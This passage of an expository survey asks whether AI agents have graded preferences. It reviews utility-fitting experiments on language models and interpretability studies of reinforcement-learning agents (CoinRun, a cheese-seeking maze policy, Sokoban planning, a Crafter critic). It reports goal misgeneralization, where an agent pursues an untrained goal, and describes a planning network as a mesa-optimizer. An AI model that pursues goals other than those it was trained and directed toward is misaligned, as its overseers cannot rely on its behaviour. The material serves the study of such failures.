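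The fact that some utility function fits an agent is not by itself evidence of a goal or an inner scale. But the utilities fitted in experiments with pairwise choices help predict behavior beyond the choices they were fitted to, unlike the utility function of a robot that just twitches, which an observer can write down only after watching it twitch.

AI Impacts also argues that coherence arguments retain some force for an agent that already has ordinary preferences. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls could become more coherent by settling on a price of twelve. It could also come to want one particular sequence of trades, but that seems much less likely. Pressure to avoid losses may therefore push agents toward a consistent rate of exchange, but the argument does not establish whether they would reach it by computing values or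 by learning the right trades.

### Committees that look like one agent

The arguments so far concern an agent whose choices fit a scale. An agent whose choices don't fit one may still have several scales inside it, so we can't safely conclude that it has none. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be viewed as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he later withdrew part of this argument.

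| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Two friends, John and David, are choosing a pizza topping together, and either can veto a swap. Both accept pepperoni in place of mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. An observer who sees only the swaps would conclude that the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If a lack of preference means equal utility, no single set of utilities fits these choices, even though each friend has a complete scale of his own. Mushroom and pepperoni would both have to equal anchovy, and therefore each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

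A single agent could behave the same way without any scales, for example by following a rule that allows only swaps from mushroom to pepperoni. An observer therefore can't tell from refused swaps whether an agent has two scales or none.

Wentworth later changed his mind and argued that such a committee might not stay as it is, because its members could both gain by giving up some vetoes. John could promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy if David promised not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and its choices would fit one scale. If the two swaps came up equally often, the friends would get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which they both prefer. If not, they could make each promise binding only with some probability, set so that they get anchovy as often as before.

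The argument has gaps, some of which *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges. It assumes that both members expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when they swap but consider it when they make promises. But if the argument works, it also weakens the inference from coherent choices to a single inner scale. After the deal, an observer would see one consistent ranking even though the two members still have different preferences about anchovies.

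### What better behavioural evidence can do

One proposed way to infer more from behaviour is to model preferences and mistakes together. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which a player's interests can conflict with the group's. Their statistical model gives each player weights for its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also lets players discount the future, plan only one step ahead, repeat their last action or make occasional random choices. Fitting all of these together predicted new choices better than assuming that players plan perfectly, and a model fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently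 predict what happened in the games.

This is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann because it makes assumptions about which mistakes are likely and tests the resulting predictions, but it can't establish that the assumptions are right. A player that reliably chose the outcome it liked least would look like one with the opposite preferences, however many games it played.

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can sometimes reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise in their choices. The method relies on the finding that people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If someone picks each of two options fairly often but picks one much faster, the difference in speed provides evidence about the strength of their preference that the frequencies don't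 provide. The method is harder to apply to a language model that answers with a single word, because the network usually does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard choices. A model that reasons in writing before it chooses can take longer over some choices, but the length of its reasoning may reflect how complicated the question is rather than how close the options are.

Experimenters can also choose the environments where they observe an agent, as in the example of the door that opens onto a cupboard. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that suitably chosen environments can reveal an agent's rewards, except for their zero point and unit, if the rewards depend only on the agent's situation. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough for an agent with a softmax policy, if the environments differ in the right ways and the observer knows the temperature.

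These results assume that the agent has the same reward function in every environment and pursues it either optimally or with a known kind of noise. Observing the agent in more environments therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which allows for any kind of mistake. Arghal and colleagues add that Amin and Singh's result requires an agent that can see everything relevant and generalise perfectly to new environments, which language models are unlikely to do. If a model opens the door in one maze and takes the coin in another, it may have the same reward function in both, or the new maze may have changed what it is trying to do.

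## Whether AI systems' choices fit a single scale

Interpretationists can attribute preference strengths to an agent only if its choices fit a scale well, though a good fit doesn't prove that the agent has an inner scale. People who doubt common scales expect the fit to break down when the options are very different in kind. In experiments so far, one set of utilities predicts most of the choices of language models and of small maze-running networks, but language models often respond inconsistently when one option gets slightly better.

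### Language models choosing between outcomes

The best-known experiment is from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They collected about 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. The answers had no consequences, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to carry out the task they picked.

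Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of them, favouring pairs that seemed close in utility, and put each question 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the amount of noise in it, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. This version of Thurstone's model lets some outcomes be noisier than others, unlike the simplest version.

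The fitted utilities predicted which outcome GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, would favour in 92.0% of held-out pairs. The same procedure scored 50.3% on a program that answered at random. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced a circular preference. Accuracy was also higher for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. They also trained probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations.

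Most of this evidence concerns how models rank outcomes. The paper's lottery test provides better evidence of how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, because it checks whether a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, matches the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the prizes. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between its size and the MMLU score. The same trend appeared when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. This suggests that the gaps between utilities carry some information about strength of preference in the more capable models, though the trend doesn't show that the remaining mismatch is small.

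The fitted utilities also partly predicted models' answers outside the one-letter format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### Maze agents trained on one goal at a time

A language model might rank outcomes consistently just because people do so in the text it learned from. Most writers, for example, treat an asteroid impact as worse than a new kayak. Brown and Young's maze agents did not learn from such text, so this explanation does not apply to them.

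Brown and Young tested 108 agents. Twelve learned to reach a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 were copies of these that then learned a second goal. Each training maze contained only one object, so training never required an agent to choose between two objects. Some test objects were green or had one of two shapes that no agent had met before. Even so, in 89.7% of held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

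Much of this coherence seems to come from agents' tendency to go for objects that shared features with their training goal. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and agents with two training goals kept some attraction to features of the first. Brown and Young built a simple model that scores an object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape. In the model, training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features and of similar ones. The model had 57 adjustable numbers shared across 298 agents (the original 108 and others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze). It predicted the agents' preferences better than several alternatives, including one that ignored all but the last stage of training.

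An agent that heads for whatever most resembles its old goal will make coherent choices, with resemblance as the scale. It is unclear whether that scale counts as a valuation or a description. The result comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one training run per agent, so other agents' choices may be less coherent.

### Making an outcome better step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set language models a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. These 100 ladders were kept from an initial 146. People had revised 35 of them, and a second language model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether the intended order was clear.

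They compared every version with the same 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For one ladder and one alternative, the results form a curve of seven win rates, from the worst version to the best. This curve passes:

10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90%

This one fails, because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth:

10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75%, 90%

A curve passes if it is monotone, meaning it never falls. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model produces 3,000 curves. The table shows the share that passed for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out some thinking before answering).

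| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Across the 16 configurations Ajayi and colleagues tested, models passed an average of 59.5% of curves. Reasoning greatly improved the results of every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models did not consistently do better either. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. They add that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

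The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a flat curve also passes. If an alternative is so attractive that a model picks it over all seven versions every time, the curve is seven zeros and counts as a success. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, and only about 60% of its curves showed a clear upward trend in a statistical test, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Some of Opus's lead may come from comparisons in which the version made no difference to its choice.

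### Why good predictions and failed curves can coexist

Despite these failures, the models can usually tell which version is better. They picked the better one about 97% of the time when Ajayi and colleagues put two versions from the same ladder side by side. The step on the ladder also helped to predict choices against the 30 alternatives. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a regression using only the step and the identity of the alternative, then tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. Given one trial in which a model chose the ladder version and one in which it chose the alternative, the regression assigned the first trial a higher probability of choosing the ladder version 91.8% of the time. This fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the steps.

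Part of the explanation is that a model can get most steps right and still fail a large share of curves, because each curve has six steps and one fall is enough to fail it. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only 61% of curves (0.92⁶) would pass, which is close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found.

The two kinds of test also compare outcomes at different distances on the scale. Every step on a ladder compares close neighbours, but a utility model can put close neighbours in the wrong order and still predict most choices in a varied set of outcomes. This difference explains how circular preferences can be rare in random triples, which seldom contain two versions of the same event.

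Fitted utilities also average out inconsistencies that a single curve reveals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), language models chose between outcomes that included saving various numbers of people or animals. Within each group, such as the members of one religion, the fitted utilities followed the order of the numbers almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. But each utility summarised comparisons with more than a hundred other outcomes, so one odd result would barely change it. Numbers are also easier to rank than descriptions of quality.

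A falling curve can be consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' formula. Suppose B has an average utility of 0, A has 1, and an improved A has 1.2. Let the noise variance be 1 for A and B but 4 for the improved A, perhaps because its description is harder to assess. The formula then predicts that the model will pick A over B 76% of the time but the improved A over B only 70% of the time, although it will pick the improved A over A 54% of the time. This could not happen if the noise were the same for every pair. A falling curve is therefore stronger evidence against a scale with constant noise than against the existence of a single scale.

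The models picked the better version far more often than 54% of the time, though, so this example doesn't cover the typical case. Savage's boy is a closer match. The two versions of an outcome are like his two bicycles, and the fixed alternatives are like the pony. If improving an outcome barely raises its win rate against a very different alternative, a small quirk in how the model reads one sentence is enough to make the curve dip.

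Chance could also cause dips. If each win rate came from 20 independent trials, an agent whose true rates matched the passing curve above would fail more than half the time. But Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so such noise should be small. The dips more likely come from the wording of particular versions. If so, asking the same question more often would not remove them.

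Ajayi and colleagues also found that pass rates varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed an average of 38% of curves about personal freedom and 68% of curves about life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39% and 89%. They suggest that models are less coherent on subjects where people disagree in the training text, and also point to low scores on religion. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the comparison rests on three ladders about personal freedom, four about life and species, and one about religion.

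### How the form of the question changes the answer

All of these language-model experiments force the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it also favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

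The neutral answers could mean that the forced choices created preferences that GPT-4o doesn't otherwise have. They could also come from training to treat people equally when the option is available, with a real lean showing only when it isn't. A third possibility is that the lean is real but very weak, which is compatible with the dramatic exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve to each country:

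U(N) = a × ln N + b

N is the number of lives saved, *a* is how quickly utility grows with that number, and *b* is the utility of saving one life. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for the second. If the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model favours the second country 59% of the time when the numbers are equal. But because 0.1 × ln 10 is also 0.23, ten lives in the first country have the same utility as one in the second. A model can therefore have a tenfold exchange rate when it only slightly prefers one country and is not very sensitive to the number of lives.

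The order of the options also affects forced choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering A is how the model expresses indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made utilities fit much better. A bias towards A that only strong preferences can overcome would produce the same pattern. Averaging over both orders is sensible on either account, but a 50% win rate may come from a model that gives the same letter every time rather than one whose answers vary.

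Other changes of format also affected models' answers. Khan and colleagues had five models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons first, having the models rate each letter separately instead of comparing the two, and changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach each significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, though not always the same three. In a survey of opinions, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the answer's text often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

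Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, placed them inside long software logs or relabelled the options. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high even if many close pairs switch order, and most of Khan and colleagues' questions were about close pairs or mild opinions. Mazeika and colleagues also always forced a choice between two options, so they didn't test the change that most affected the country rankings.

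A model's choices can depend on context as well as format. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles and then gave them concrete choices. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to hit one or two people instead of five. Across 23 principles, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by 0.37 on average between the general question and the concrete cases. Some of this difference isn't inconsistency in the model's own preferences, because one general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and a model could believe that they do and still choose differently itself.

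### Whether judgments of strength add up

Nearly all of the tests so far check the order of options or the direction of a change. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the strength of preferences directly by asking for amounts of money. Each prompt briefly described what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and the model estimated what that person would pay, so the amounts describe the person's preferences, not the model's.

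Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and the tickets cost $350 and $280. A is then worth $50 more to the person than its price, and B $20 more, so B would have to be $30 cheaper for the person to be indifferent between them. If the model gives a different figure when asked directly how much B's price would have to change, its answers don't fit a single dollar scale. The direct figure should also equal the price change that would make a third offer as good as A, plus the change that would make B as good as that third offer at its original price.

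Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups by subject and description. No model's answers fitted a single scale in every group, and five of the six models' answers didn't fit one in any group. The models were much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was. Direct comparisons conflicted with the valuations of separate items in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, but the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%.

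Some of the conflicts were small. After the best possible fit, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. The test also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally at every price, which may not be true of the person in the description. People's answers to such questions depend on how an interviewer asks them, so the models may be no less consistent than the people they stand in for, but Ford and colleagues did not run the test on people.

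The study is indirect evidence about preference strength in language models, because a model could judge someone else's budget poorly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

### How the three views interpret the results

For an interpretationist, a pattern can be real without being perfect, as Dennett's gliders are. A set of utilities that predicts 92% of GPT-4o's held-out choices is a good reason to attribute preferences to it, including large differences in strength. The failed curves limit how precise those strengths can be. If no assignment of utilities predicts how a model treats the fourth and fifth steps of a ladder, on this view there may be no fact about exactly how much more it favours one than the other. The neutral answers about countries raise a harder problem, because an interpretationist must decide whether the pattern to explain includes both formats or only the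 forced choices.

Realists can accept either result. A valuation inside the network could rise at every step of a ladder while something later in the computation, such as a bias towards one letter, made the choices fall at some steps. The maze agents' choices could also fit a scale just because the network detects resemblance. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders would help separate these possibilities, since researchers could check whether a candidate value signal keeps rising at the steps where the model's choices fall.

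The contrast between 97% accuracy within ladders and 59.5% of curves passing against other outcomes is roughly what someone who doubts common scales would predict. An agent that only compares options should choose well when one option is plainly a better version of the other, and erratically when the two have little in common. Reasoning also helped, which might suggest that models work out trade-offs when asked instead of looking them up. Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning instead brings out values that are already there, because it helped least in the subjects where models were least coherent. But among the GPT-5.4 models it helped most where coherence was lowest, so the evidence is mixed. The accuracy on held-out pairs is harder to explain without a common scale, because many of those pairs compare very different outcomes. Separate comparisons would have to agree with one another remarkably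 well for one number per outcome to predict so many of them.

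## What has been found inside reinforcement-learning agents

Designers build a value estimate into many reinforcement-learning agents, so these agents are a natural place to look for an internal measure of how strongly an agent prefers things. Whether the estimate affects the agent's choices depends on the design.

### Value estimates that designers build in

A Q-learner, such as the Atari-playing DQN, takes whichever action it estimates to be best, so its estimates cause its choices. In an actor-critic agent, the actor (the policy) chooses actions, and the critic (a value function) estimates the total future reward from the current situation.

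During training, the critic's estimates are the benchmark for the actor's moves. Suppose the critic values the current position at 5, and the agent steps left, receives no reward and reaches a position that the critic values at 7. With a discount of 0.9, the step was worth 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. That is 1.3 more than the critic's estimate of 5, so training makes the step more likely next time. Once training ends, a designer could usually delete the critic without changing what the agent does. *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends what a student should learn next, runs only its actor when in use. During training, its critic receives a simulated student's changing level of mastery, which the actor never receives.

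Some actor-critic agents use their value estimates to choose actions. In *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects, the actor proposes 32 candidate actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value, so changing those estimates would change what the robot does. But in an ordinary actor-critic agent, a value output shows only that the training method required one, so it is weak evidence of an inner preference.

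The actor could still use information about value from deeper in the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes a common design in which the actor and critic share their early layers before splitting into separate outputs. It adds that the two may need different features, since the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts reward. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* by giving each its own network. They trained agents to play simple video games with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. The table shows how the information in each network's features differed from that in shared layers.

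| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

In the second row, the separate actor's features carried more information about future reward than shared features did, even though they weren't trained to predict it. One likely reason is that good choices depend on facts, such as the distance to a goal, that also predict reward. A probe could therefore find information about value in an actor that doesn't use value to choose its actions.

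### When the value output and the behaviour disagree

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one it earned reward for. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent miss the coin much less often.

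The agent's critic had also learned to value the wrong thing, but its estimates did not match the agent's behavior. Across 950 images, its value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

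No training level contained a wall like this, so neither output was trained on one. But unfamiliar situations are when an observer would most want to know what an agent values, and someone who relied on the critic here would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Other agents in the same study showed tendencies that their training hadn't determined. One was trained to reach a yellow line, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's maze agents usually favoured shape. Another was rewarded only for opening chests, and was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. This behaviour doesn't show whether either agent had an inner value for gems or keys.

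### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside such an agent used another of Langosco and colleagues' networks. It controls a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

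Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In eleven channels, high activations marked the location of the cheese. The researchers set a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

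Editing the channels gave only partial control over the mouse. It was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner. In small mazes, the average probability of each step along the path to the target was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

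A second experiment tested whether the eleven channels carry anything besides the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. They then checked whether this changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. It did in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry location, with some influence from other features.

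Critics asked why this should count as a motivation rather than a belief about where the cheese is, since changing such a belief would change where the mouse goes but not how much it wants cheese. The researchers replied that any motivation must ultimately be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, and that the cheese channels seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. That is a reasonable account of how a goal could be built, but it doesn't identify a quantity that measures how much the mouse favours cheese.

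The results of steering the whole layer also fit the critics' reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there. Adding it had no effect. This makes sense if the vector signals that cheese is present, because the network can already detect the cheese. If the vector measured desire, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit, unless the pursuit was already at its strongest. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

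### Do fixed values explain the mouse's choices?

The mouse might still give the cheese and the corner a fixed value each, and discount both by the number of steps needed to reach them. Suppose each is worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Cheese 8 steps away is then worth 4.3 and a corner 12 steps away is worth 2.8, so the mouse should prefer the cheese. Straight-line distance doesn't affect these values, so cheese that is close by but 8 steps away along a winding path is still worth 4.3.

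To test this, the researchers ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes. They discarded mazes with no decision square and those with cheese in its usual corner, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in most of them, so a forecaster who always predicted cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
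- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when each distance was shorter. Leaving out the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner reduced the accuracy of predicting whether the mouse reached the cheese to 75.9%. This is hard to explain if the mouse's values are fixed, because that distance doesn't affect how soon the mouse can reach either one. A better explanation is that the mouse goes for cheese more readily in mazes that resemble those it trained in, where the cheese was always near the corner. Shard theory predicts this dependence on the situation, and several of the researchers saw the result as support for the theory.

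The evidence on the straight-line distance to the cheese is weaker. Dropping either measure of distance to the cheese lowered accuracy only slightly, to between 81.7% and 81.9%. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line measure made no difference. The researchers called their statistics suggestive rather than rigorous, and said a more complex utility function might fit, such as one that rewards the mouse at every step for being near the corner and gives a fixed bonus for cheese. Choices at a single square also can't show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze.

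So the regressions count against one simple pair of values but don't rule out every possible scale. The mixed behaviour may also reflect narrow training, as some critics argued. Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse reached the cheese more often in new mazes when it had trained on mazes where the cheese could appear in a larger region. But Mini and colleagues saw mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with regions of different sizes.

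### An agent with several targets

The mouse had one rewarded target, so its network didn't need to rank targets. Researchers later trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which an agent needs a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. They then put the keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to any of them, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

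The network used the same channels for all four targets, and the channels responded at different levels to different targets. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent collect the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first in 52%.

The effect of the shift suggests that these levels are not a scale of preference. If each activation measured how good it would be to visit a square, adding the same amount everywhere would not change a simple comparison between squares, because the differences between them would stay the same. The researchers suggest that the shift makes the activations resemble those from a later stage of the game. Strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each item. In one episode, a channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Setting the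 activations in some arms to zero sent the agent to the remaining arm, whichever item was there.

This explanation fits the green key better than the red one, since the researchers could not say why a negative shift should favour red. Most of the results also come from one saved version of one network, and the shifts pushed it into states that it doesn't normally reach. The experiments show a representation of where to go next and how far the game has progressed, but not a graded value for each item.

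### A network that plans

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on the game represented its own future actions about 50 steps ahead. It sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more computation before committing to a plan.

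Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network plans. It stores its plan in what they call path channels. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The network builds its plan in three steps:

1. It activates short stretches of path next to the boxes and the targets.
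2. It extends these stretches square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase dead ends.
3. If two directions compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Rewriting the path channels to specify a different move succeeded 88.1% of the time.

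Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues think these activations also resemble estimates of value. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation. Both spread along possible routes, and the network selects the route with the strongest activation. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes this as "sort of a value function".

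The resemblance does not extend to preference strength. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training, so a route that is ten steps longer loses it a full point, as much as it earns for putting a box on a target. The path activations don't reflect this difference. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. An observer could fit a utility to the network's preference for short routes, but the network seems to have no number for how much better a short route is.

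The researchers suspect that the network's critic estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic calculates its value output from the plan, and the plan does not depend on that output.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for plans that score well on some objective. The network does develop alternative routes and select among them, and the selection affects what it does. It is more debatable whether a path's strength counts as a score on an objective, because that strength depends partly on which route finished first and on built-in biases toward certain directions. The network is good evidence of an inner plan and target, but much weaker evidence of a graded preference.

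### Graded value in a critic

The clearest graded values come from a critic. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, such as collecting a diamond. It also earns 0.1 points for each unit of health it recovers and loses 0.1 points for each unit of damage. Naderi and colleagues changed one part of a situation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

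One experiment compared the critic's estimate with water in view to its estimate without it, and called the difference the advantage of water. This advantage was calculated with the agent's health high or low, and with its own water supply full or empty. If the critic's estimate depends on need, the advantage should be positive, and largest when health is low and the water supply is empty. This held in 82.25% of 9,473 situations, and the same test with food succeeded in 83.24% of 9,692. If the four advantages came in random order, the test would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

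The critic's estimates also depended on whether the agent could collect the diamond. Collecting one requires an iron pickaxe, and in 95.61% of cases the critic's estimate was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. These estimates therefore come in degrees and change with the agent's circumstances, much as the monkeys' neurons responded less to glucose once the monkeys were full.

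But Naderi and colleagues did not test whether the actor uses any of this. Their most suggestive evidence is that the agent often walked into lava, which ends an episode with no loss of points, when the critic's estimate was negative. The agent did walk into lava in 69.0% of 10,000 episodes, and the estimate was negative just beforehand in 71.84% of those cases. Once the agent has completed most of the tasks, it has little left to earn. A unit of health lost now and recovered ten steps later changes the discounted total by −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01, so ending the episode can be better than continuing.

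The actor may enter lava in response to a low estimate of value, but it could also have learned to do so without using the estimate, because entering lava worked out better in training. The same rewards trained the actor and the part that estimates value, so they would tend to agree even if neither used the other's results. Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent with a two-point penalty for dying, and it stopped ending episodes this way. This doesn't show whether the actor uses the estimate, because the penalty changed what both parts learned.

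### Why value can be too little to act on

Even an accurate value estimate may not contain enough information to choose an action. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show this with an agent on a number line that can move one step left or right. When the agent is at 5, goals at 4 and 6 are equally far away and so have the same value. A network that encodes only the distance to the goal can calculate this value perfectly but does not have the information needed to choose a direction.

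They call an encoding Z of a goal action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

Here S is the situation, G is the goal and A is the best action. The formula means that once the situation and the encoding are known, the goal adds no information about the best action. An encoding is value-sufficient if the same is true of the value V. On the number line, distance is value-sufficient, but it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the best action if both goals are equally likely. Direction determines the best action but not the value.

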